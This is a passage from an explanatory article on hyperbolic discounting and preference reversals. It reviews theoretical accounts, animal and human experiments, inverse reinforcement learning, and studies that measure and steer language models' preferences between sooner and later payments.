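The freelancer's preference reverses when the earlier payment is SD/(L−S) days away. For a choice between 100 and 110 a day later, the reversal comes at 10 days. A hyperbolic agent's reversal point approaches the same value as κ becomes extremely large. When the earlier payment is 20 days away, the rates are 5.00 and 5.24 per day, so she prefers the 110. When it is 5 days away, they are 20.0 and 18.3, so she prefers the 100.

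If a worker can take only one job a day, finishing early brings no further income, so she picks the larger payment. If she can invest an early payment at interest rate r but still has to wait for her next job, she discounts exponentially, with weight e^(−rD). If her wealth earns interest and she can start another job as soon as she is paid, the weight is e^(−rD)/(1+D/t), provided the payments are small compared with her wealth.

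For larger payments, the choice also depends on the agent's wealth. Adamou and colleagues consider a choice between $1,000 after one year and $2,500 after two, with 3 percent interest. If the agent starts with $500, its wealth grows faster with the $1,000, at a rate of 1.1 per year against 0.9. If it starts with $5,500, its wealth grows faster with the $2,500, at 0.21 against 0.19. The best choice changes at a wealth of about $2,277, so a small difference in wealth near that level can lengthen the planned horizon by a year.

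do Nascimento (2019), in *Rational hyperbolic discounting*, obtains similar reversals for uncertain payments by assuming that a payment twice as far away comes half as often. An agent offered a fifth of its wealth at the next step or two fifths a step later takes the smaller payment. If both are one step further away, it waits for the larger.

Adamou and colleagues describe such a reversal as a change of circumstances, not a change of mind, because the agent always prefers faster growth. The reversal is still inconsistent by Lattimore and Hutter's definition.

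The main weakness is the assumption that the agent could repeat the present choice indefinitely. With one day to go, the freelancer acts as if she could earn 100 every day. If she knew that other work would bring her 8 a day, finishing a day earlier would be worth less than the extra 10 from the larger payment, and she would prefer the 110 however far off the payments were. Adamou and colleagues concede that their model becomes unrealistic when the earlier payment is very close, which is when the reversals matter most. Dasgupta and Maskin also find it unclear why an agent should maximise its reward per unit of time instead of its total reward.

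### Are the risks plausible?

Adamou and colleagues object that Sozou's account produces a hyperbola only if the uncertainty about the hazard rate takes one particular form. This is true of the exact formula, but other priors also give weights that fall more slowly than an exponential at long delays. With a uniform prior on the hazard rate between 0 and 0.5, the weight at delay d is (1−e^(−0.5d))/(0.5d). At delay 10 this equals 0.20, compared with 0.29 for the hyperbola with the same mean hazard rate and 0.08 for the exponential.

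The shape of the discount curve at long delays depends on whether the hazard rate could be almost zero. If the agent knows that the rate is at least 0.01 per day, the weight on a reward d days away shrinks by a further factor of e^(−0.01d), and discounting becomes nearly exponential at long delays. Collins notes that the open question is which hazards people faced as they evolved, and that Sozou proposed comparing species that live with different dangers.

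The model has another problem for human lifespans, because the risk of death rises with age after childhood. Halevy shows that uncertainty can outweigh ageing if people differ in frailty and learn about their own by surviving. With an exponential prior, this requires the agent's expected hazard rate to start above the rate at which ageing increases it. If ageing raised the risk of death by 8 percent a year, the agent would have to start by expecting a yearly hazard above 8 percent, which is far too high for a healthy young adult.

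The risk that someone breaks a promise could be larger, but it would have to be high to explain steep discounting. A κ of 0.25 per day implies that one promise in five fails by tomorrow. Adamou and colleagues point out that the real risk in many experiments is negligible. Halevy replies that people may judge promises by their experience outside the laboratory and be unable to drop their habitual caution. He cites a 1956 study by Alvin Mahrer, in which children chose delayed rewards more often once they had more reason to trust the person promising the rewards.

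This reply makes steep discounting easier to understand, but a habit that doesn't change with new evidence is equivalent to a fixed κ, so an agent with that habit lacks the learner's consistency. The reply can also be tested. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* separates two assumptions in Sozou's account: that the subjective probability of receiving a reward falls hyperbolically with delay, and that people value the reward at its expected value. Someone who takes 100 today despite believing there is a 99 percent chance of receiving 110 tomorrow violates the second assumption, because the expected value of waiting is 108.9.

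### Can someone exploit the agent?

An agent with a fixed κ can lose money to a trader who knows its discount function. Suppose a naive agent with κ = 0.25 owns a claim to 100 on day 12. On day 0, the trader offers to exchange it for 110 on day 13, and the agent will pay up to 0.88 for the exchange. On day 12, the agent values the 110 at only 88, so it will pay up to 12 to get the 100 back. After both trades, the agent has what it started with, less up to 12.88 in fees.

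The learner pays for the first exchange but refuses the second, because on day 12 it values the 110 at 103.5. A trader who knows the true hazard rate may still profit from the learner, but only by being better informed.

The growth-maximising freelancer can still lose money, even though she always prefers faster growth. With 20 days to go before a payment of 100, she would exchange it for 110 a day later. With 5 days to go, she would give up the 110 for any payment above 91.67 on the earlier date, so she could end up with less than the original 100 on the same day.

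Such a trader must be present at both times and needs an agent that cannot foresee the second trade. A sophisticated agent with κ = 0.25 would turn down the first exchange unless it could also commit to keeping the 110. Even without a trader, a naive agent with a fixed κ of 10 never sets out round the simulated loop. A learner that starts with the same κ sets out after taking one small reward, when its steepness has fallen to 0.91.

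## Do people, animals and AI systems show these reversals?

Most experiments compare choices at different delays on a single day, so they cannot show whether people will keep to a plan. To find out, researchers have to ask the same people again when the earlier reward is due.

### Pigeons and food

Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, gave six hungry pigeons a choice between two keys. A peck on the green key brought 2 seconds of access to food after t seconds. A peck on the white key brought 4 seconds of access after t + 4 seconds. The researchers varied t from almost zero to 12 seconds, changing it only once the birds' choices had settled, so the experiment took 320 sessions over 11 months.

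With t close to zero, all six birds preferred the smaller reward. They all switched to the larger one before t had grown to 8 seconds. When the researchers set t back to almost zero, four birds returned to the smaller reward and two kept choosing the larger.

If twice as much time at the food is worth twice as much, the reversal formula for p = 1 gives

t* = 4 − 1/κ seconds.

A bird that takes the smaller reward when it is immediate therefore has a κ above 0.25 per second, and should switch to the larger reward before t reaches 4. If a bird switched later, either its tail exponent p would be above 1 or it would value the longer access at less than twice the shorter.

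The design is also relevant to two of the arguments that hyperbolic choices can be reasonable. Every trial lasted 60 seconds whatever the bird chose, so taking the early food did not bring the next choice sooner. Adamou and colleagues' account implies that an agent in that position should pick the larger reward, unless it ignores the wait after eating. Sozou's account does not easily explain the four birds that switched back, because after about 13,000 trials a bird that learned from experience would have concluded that delayed food was safe. The other two birds chose as such a learner would, but they may just have formed a habit.

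In these trials, a single peck fixed the choice, so no bird could make a plan and then break it. The same is true of a 1981 experiment by Leonard Green and colleagues, which Holt (2009) describes in *Temporal Discounting*. The pigeons strongly preferred the larger reward when they chose well before the food was due, and the smaller one when they chose shortly before.

In another experiment, pigeons could peck a coloured key early in the trial to prevent the tempting option from appearing later. Three of ten birds learned to do this consistently, and they did not peck the key when it had no such effect. Dasgupta and Maskin's prediction that animals would learn to prevent themselves from switching later therefore held for a minority of the birds.

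### People choosing between dated payments

Green, Fristoe and Myerson ran a comparable test on people in 1994, using hypothetical money. Participants chose between $20 and $50, $100 and $250, or $500 and $1,250, with the larger sum always coming later. Collins's *Exponential discounting anomalies* gives the example of a choice between $20 now and $50 in three months, followed by a choice between $20 in a week and $50 in three months and a week. Holt reports that when the gap between the payments was fixed, for example at a year, more people chose the $50 as both payments moved further into the future.

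The researchers also looked for the delays at which each person's preference changed. Let the smaller sum come after t and the larger after T. In all three pairs, the larger sum is 2.5 times the smaller, so a person with hyperbolic weights and p = 1 is indifferent when

T = 2.5t + 1.5/κ.

For an exponential discounter, T is t plus a constant, so both functions predict a straight line, but the hyperbolic line is steeper. The measured lines started higher for larger sums, so people discounted large sums less steeply. The fitted κ was 2.75 times as high for $50 as for $1,250. For most individuals, the points curved away from a straight line, which neither function explains.

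This effect of the amount makes reversals weaker evidence for hyperbolic discounting. Suppose someone discounts exponentially but uses γ = 0.900 per day for a payment of 100 and γ = 0.905 for a payment of 110. On the day the 100 is due, the 110 due a day later is worth 99.6, so they take the 100. Thirty days earlier, the 110 is worth 4.98 and the 100 is worth 4.24, so they prefer the 110. Their preference reverses even though both discount functions are exponential.

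The shape of the whole curve is better evidence. Myerson and Green (1995), in *Discounting of delayed rewards*, found that hyperbola-like functions described the choices of individual young adults better than exponential ones. Green, Myerson and Macaux, in *Temporal discounting when the choice is between two delayed rewards*, found that people discounted the later of two payments less when the sooner one was further away. "Hyperbola-like" usually means the researchers let the tail exponent, p, vary. With p fixed at 1, the fitted curve tends to be too high at short delays and too low at long ones. A larger κ with a p below 1 corrects both errors.

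Reversals can be very common when the experimenter chooses suitable delays. In Kirby and Herrnstein's *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995), 34 of 36 participants switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as both delays shrank.

### Can a person's steepness predict the reversal?

A harder test is to measure how steeply someone discounts and then predict where their preference will reverse. Glautier, Eisenbarth and Macaskill (2022) did this in *In search of the preference reversal zone*, a preregistered online study, with the design and analysis fixed in advance. Participants answered 160 questions that measured how steeply they discounted hypothetical payments of £820 and £1,000. A program then used the answers to calculate delays for each person. If the predictions were right, the person would always wait for the £1,000 when the gap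 between the payments was short and always take the £820 when it was long. With a gap in between, they would plan to wait but take the £820 once it was available immediately.

The predictions for short and long gaps mostly held, but very few people reversed at the intermediate gaps. Most took the £820 both times, so they were more impatient than their earlier answers implied. One likely reason is that delays averaged 4.3 months in the first questions but 54.4 months in the test. The predictions therefore relied on extending the fitted curve far beyond most of the data, and reversals might have appeared at shorter gaps.

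The comparison of the two discount functions was also inconclusive. The hyperbolic model predicted the test choices better for 75 of the 107 people in the analysis. But when the researchers fitted both models to all the answers, an exponential model with one discount rate did best. The sample was selective, too. Of 282 people who completed the first stage, the researchers excluded 89 for erratic answers and 84 because their fitted exponential rates did not allow a reversal.

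Predictions for individuals have done no better in other tests. In a 2010 experiment described by Glautier and colleagues, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher added 60 days to both delays. In the choices where a hyperbola predicted a reversal, most people didn't change their preference, and those who did were as likely to become less patient as more patient. Predictions for groups have worked better. In a 2019 study, smokers with a higher κ needed a longer delay before both rewards to choose the later one, as the formula for t* implies.

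The measured steepness of discounting depends on how the experimenter asks. Holt found the delay or amount at which people were indifferent between an immediate and a later payment, then presented the same amounts and delays in a different format. The answers were reliable when the experimenter had found this point by adjusting the immediate payment, but the format affected them when the experimenter had adjusted the delay or the later payment.

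### Asking the same people again

In a 2015 experiment, Halevy asked participants about delaying a payment by a week, and repeated the question four weeks later. At least half were time-consistent, but only three quarters of those had stationary preferences on the first day. About half of the inconsistent participants also had stationary preferences.

If exactly half of the people were consistent, these figures imply that two thirds of those with non-stationary answers later changed their ranking, but so did 40 percent of those with stationary answers. Non-stationary answers were therefore only a weak sign that someone would later break a plan.

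People who change their minds also don't always become more impatient. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four Days Later in Cincinnati*, asked people to choose between an earlier and a later payment, first several weeks ahead and again just before the earlier one was due. Hyperbolic discounting predicts more switches to the earlier payment than away from it, but the two kinds of switch were equally common.

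People show present bias more clearly in choices about work than in choices about money. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) had people divide tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates. Participants chose once in advance and again on the first of the two dates, when they assigned about 9 percent less work to that day than they had in advance. The estimated present-bias parameter β was about 0.9 for work and 0.97 for money, where 1 means no present bias. People who postponed more work were more likely to want a binding commitment.

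The 9 percent shift is a change within a plan, like that of Strotz's consumer, and would not always be enough to reverse an all-or-nothing choice. People may show less present bias with money because receiving a payment is different from enjoying it. Someone with savings can spend the same amount today whichever payment they choose, but they can't easily move an unpleasant hour of work to another day once they have agreed to do it.

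Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, find present bias on average but disagree about its size. In *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021) collected 81 estimates from 62 papers. The average β was 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards. They also found signs that researchers were more likely to publish results showing strong present bias, and correcting for this raised the overall estimate of β to 0.87.

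In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) analysed 220 estimates from 28 articles. All the experiments asked people to divide a budget between two dates instead of choosing one payment. Imai and colleagues again found present bias on average, with wide variation and modest selective reporting. The type of reward explained much of the variation, although less after they corrected for selective reporting. The β = 0.6 that Laibson used for illustration is well below the averages for money.

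### Is the difficulty of valuing delays part of the explanation?

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Time*, argue that people's choices look hyperbolic largely because delayed rewards are hard to value. They gave people payments that arrived immediately but shrank by a fixed percentage a given number of times. No one had to wait, so impatience could not affect the correct answer. People made the same kinds of error as in choices about delay. Those who made larger errors in the immediate problems tended to make more anomalous choices between payments on different dates.

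Such errors can imitate a hyperbola. Suppose someone's true discount rate is 4 percent a month. They value an immediate 100 correctly but are unsure what a delayed 100 is worth, so their answer moves a fifth of the way from the true value towards 50.

| Delay of the 100 | True value | Stated value | Apparent monthly discount since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | |
| 1 month | 96.0 | 86.8 | 13.2% |
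| 12 months | 61.3 | 59.0 | 3.4% |
| 36 months | 23.0 | 28.4 | 3.0% |

This person can also reverse a preference. If their valuations scale in proportion to the amount, they prefer 110 in twelve months to 100 in eleven months, but take 100 today over 110 in a month because they value the later payment at only 95.5. The 110 is really worth 105.6 to them, so the switch is a mistake by their own standards, whereas a truly hyperbolic agent regards it as an improvement when it makes it. Helping this person with the calculation might therefore work better than having them commit to a choice in advance.

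The evidence means that a fitted κ or β may combine impatience with errors in valuing money over time, but it does not rule out genuine present bias. Such errors cannot easily explain why the same people postpone work when the day arrives and also want to stop themselves from doing so.

### What can an observer infer from choices?

When an experimenter states the rewards and dates, a person's choices can reveal their discount weights, but each point of indifference gives only one ratio of weights. Someone who is indifferent between $100 today and $125 in a week could be a hyperbolic discounter with κ = 0.25 per week or an exponential discounter with γ = 0.8 per week. To wait two weeks, the hyperbolic discounter wants $150 and the exponential one wants $156.25, a difference that ordinary inconsistency in people's answers can easily hide. To wait ten weeks, they want $350 and $931.

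Outside an experiment, the observer usually doesn't know the rewards either. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2025) proved in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* that unlimited observations can leave the rewards ambiguous even if the observer knows the discount function.

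One of their examples is a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later is 30. With κ = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once the agent has the membership, though, it values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1 and doesn't go. A naive agent therefore buys the membership and never exercises, while a sophisticated one foresees this and doesn't buy it.

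An observer who knows the rewards can rule out exponential discounting by watching the naive agent, because no exponential agent would pay for the membership and then leave without learning anything new. The observer learns much less from the sophisticated agent, because an exponential agent with γ below about 0.59 would also go straight home.

The problem is worse when the rewards are unknown. Suppose an agent with κ = 1, which values a reward one step away at half its size, can end a task by taking option A, worth 4 immediately, or choose option B. In Skalse and Abate's models, agents choose partly at random but favour better actions, so how often the agent chooses each option can show that B is worth 5 to it. B might bring a reward of 10 at the next step, or it might bring 10 immediately and −10 at the next step, since 10 − 5 is also 5.

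To act on the agent's behalf with γ = 0.9, an assistant has to determine which is true. B is worth 9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so it is better than A only in the first. Watching the same choice for longer doesn't help, but seeing the agent choose when the later part of B is two steps away instead of one would, because B would then be worth 3.3 to the agent in the first case and 6.7 in the second.

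Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in almost every environment where all tasks eventually end, unless the agent's weights and the assistant's weights fall by the same proportion at the first step. For the agent with κ = 1, the assistant would need γ = 0.5. Even then, if the two discount functions differ at later delays that the agent could reach, the ambiguity leads to a different best policy in some environment. Skalse and Abate leave open what happens if the observer assumes the wrong discount function, which is likely when the agent is a person.

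### When does an assisting system need a hyperbolic model?

A system that helps people may not need to know their exact rewards if it only has to decide when to intervene. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) studied a program that encourages a simulated person to reach a goal, such as doing physical therapy, instead of settling for a nearer distraction. An intervention temporarily lowers the person's κ. The program can fail to intervene when the person needs it, or intervene when the person would have reached the goal anyway.

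The person discounts hyperbolically with p = 1, but the program can model them as an exponential discounter with

γ = 1/(1+κ).

This is the ratio of the person's weights at the first step. Under hyperbolic discounting the ratio only rises after that, so the exponential model discounts at least as steeply as the person at every later delay. Whenever the person prefers a nearer distraction to the goal, the model predicts that preference and the program intervenes. The guarantee requires the program to assume that interventions are fully effective. It also requires a predictable environment, a person who always chooses the better option, and no rewards or penalties along the way.

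However, the program sometimes intervenes unnecessarily. With κ = 1, a distraction worth 0.5 after three steps is worth 0.125 to the person now, and a goal worth 1 after six steps is worth 0.143, so the person will pursue the goal unaided. The exponential model, with γ = 0.5, gives them values of 0.063 and 0.016, so the program intervenes anyway.

Another common approximation uses the mean hazard rate from Sozou's model, which gives γ = e^(−κ). This value is always lower than 1/(1+κ), so it also misses no necessary intervention under the same assumptions, but it causes more unnecessary ones. For κ = 1 it is 0.37, compared with 0.5 for 1/(1+κ), and for κ = 5 it is 0.007, compared with 0.17.

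Moore and colleagues then tested the models in 1,000 random environments with 8 to 20 states, without most of those assumptions. When the program was given a description of how the environment worked, the hyperbolic model did as well as a program with perfect information about the person. When the program had to learn how the environment worked from experience, the exponential model with γ = 1/(1+κ) did better, even though the person discounted hyperbolically. The hyperbolic model predicted the person's values more accurately on average, but its mistakes more often led the program to withhold help. Using more computing time to improve the hyperbolic approximation did not eliminate the difference.

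The best exponential factor also depended on the situation. For people with a small κ, the mean hazard rate gave slightly better results than 1/(1+κ). A program that learned γ from data did worse early on than one with a fixed γ, but the difference shrank when the goal was further away.

These results support using a simple model when the program knows κ but has little experience of the environment. They provide little evidence about preference reversals, because the simulated people did not replan in the way that causes them. A person who intends to exercise tomorrow might accept a binding appointment today. The appointment is useful if the person would otherwise change their mind, which a model with a single γ cannot represent. The hyperbolic model may therefore be more useful for offering commitments than for timing reminders.

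### Language models and dated payments

Researchers have also asked language models to choose between payments now and payments later. These questions measure stated preferences between rewards the model never receives. They do not test whether it can pursue a reward through a long series of actions, as the agent in Lamont and colleagues' loop had to. A model may give patient answers about money and still lose track of a long task. It may also complete a long task because its instructions require it.

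Language models are in one way easier to test for reversals than people. If a model's parameters stay fixed and it has no memory of earlier conversations, its answers satisfy time invariance, apart from random variation. Non-stationary answers on a single day are then enough to show that the model would reverse a preference if asked again later.

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues tested 12 models from OpenAI, xAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Google and Alibaba. Each model was given a list of eight choices between small payments, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and had to name the first question where it would choose the later payment. The researchers converted this switch point into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. They did not report a discount curve, so the results don't show whether any model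 discounts hyperbolically.

The researchers also told each model to be future-oriented or present-oriented and compared the resulting discount factors. A fully responsive model would show a difference of 0.33, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini came close. Some models, including GPT-4o, shifted in the opposite direction to the instruction. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, which may reflect a fixed way of responding to the list more than a stable level of patience.

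DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini also chose later payments when told to act as a finance minister and earlier ones when told to imagine a disaster. Telling a model that it was a person in Iran, the United States or Europe had no clear effect on any of the 12 models. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the differences between companies may no longer hold.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed study that focuses on one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. It used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between an immediate and a delayed payment. The language models it reports on had a κ below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people, so a payment loses half its value after more than 200 days for the models and about 77 days for people. Asking for step-by-step reasoning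 made a 4-billion-parameter model more present-biased but an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

The questionnaire converts answers into κ by assuming a hyperbola, so a low κ shows patience but doesn't confirm that the discounting is hyperbolic. Rios-Sialer and colleagues say it is an open question whether hyperbolic functions fit language models. The questionnaire also cannot reveal a reversal, because one payment is always immediate.

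In a second test, Qwen3-4B chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and the prompt said when the outcome would be judged. When that deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller payment could arrive in time. The model still chose the larger one 47 to 53 percent of the time, mainly because its answer depended on the order of the options. Without a deadline, changing the order hardly affected its preference. The model was therefore patient in ordinary choices but did not use a time limit sensibly.

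Of the 30 models in this comparison, only frontier models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and the Claude family almost always (in 95 to 100 percent of cases) chose the payment that could arrive in time. But the smaller Claude models relied on a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines.

Reasoning before answering may make AI models more consistent in general. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models broke basic rules of consistent choice less often when they reasoned first. But these rules concern choices under risk, and the researchers still list a "limited representation of monetary depreciation" among the ways the models differ from people.

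Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed Qwen3-4B's preference by altering its activations. They found a direction in the activations that distinguishes short-term from long-term answers, and added a multiple of it while the model was running. At layer 22, with a strength of 50, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4. Reversing the direction made short-term answers more likely.

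The logarithm of the odds rose gradually with the strength of the intervention, from 0.17 without it to 0.68 at a strength of 20, 0.93 at 30 and 1.39 at 50. A program that always picks the more likely answer could still switch suddenly when the odds pass one to one, just as an agent switches plans at a critical value of κ. But the strength of the intervention is not a measure of κ, and no one fitted a discount curve at each setting. At a strength of 60, the model's text got worse, which limits how far this method can shift the preference.
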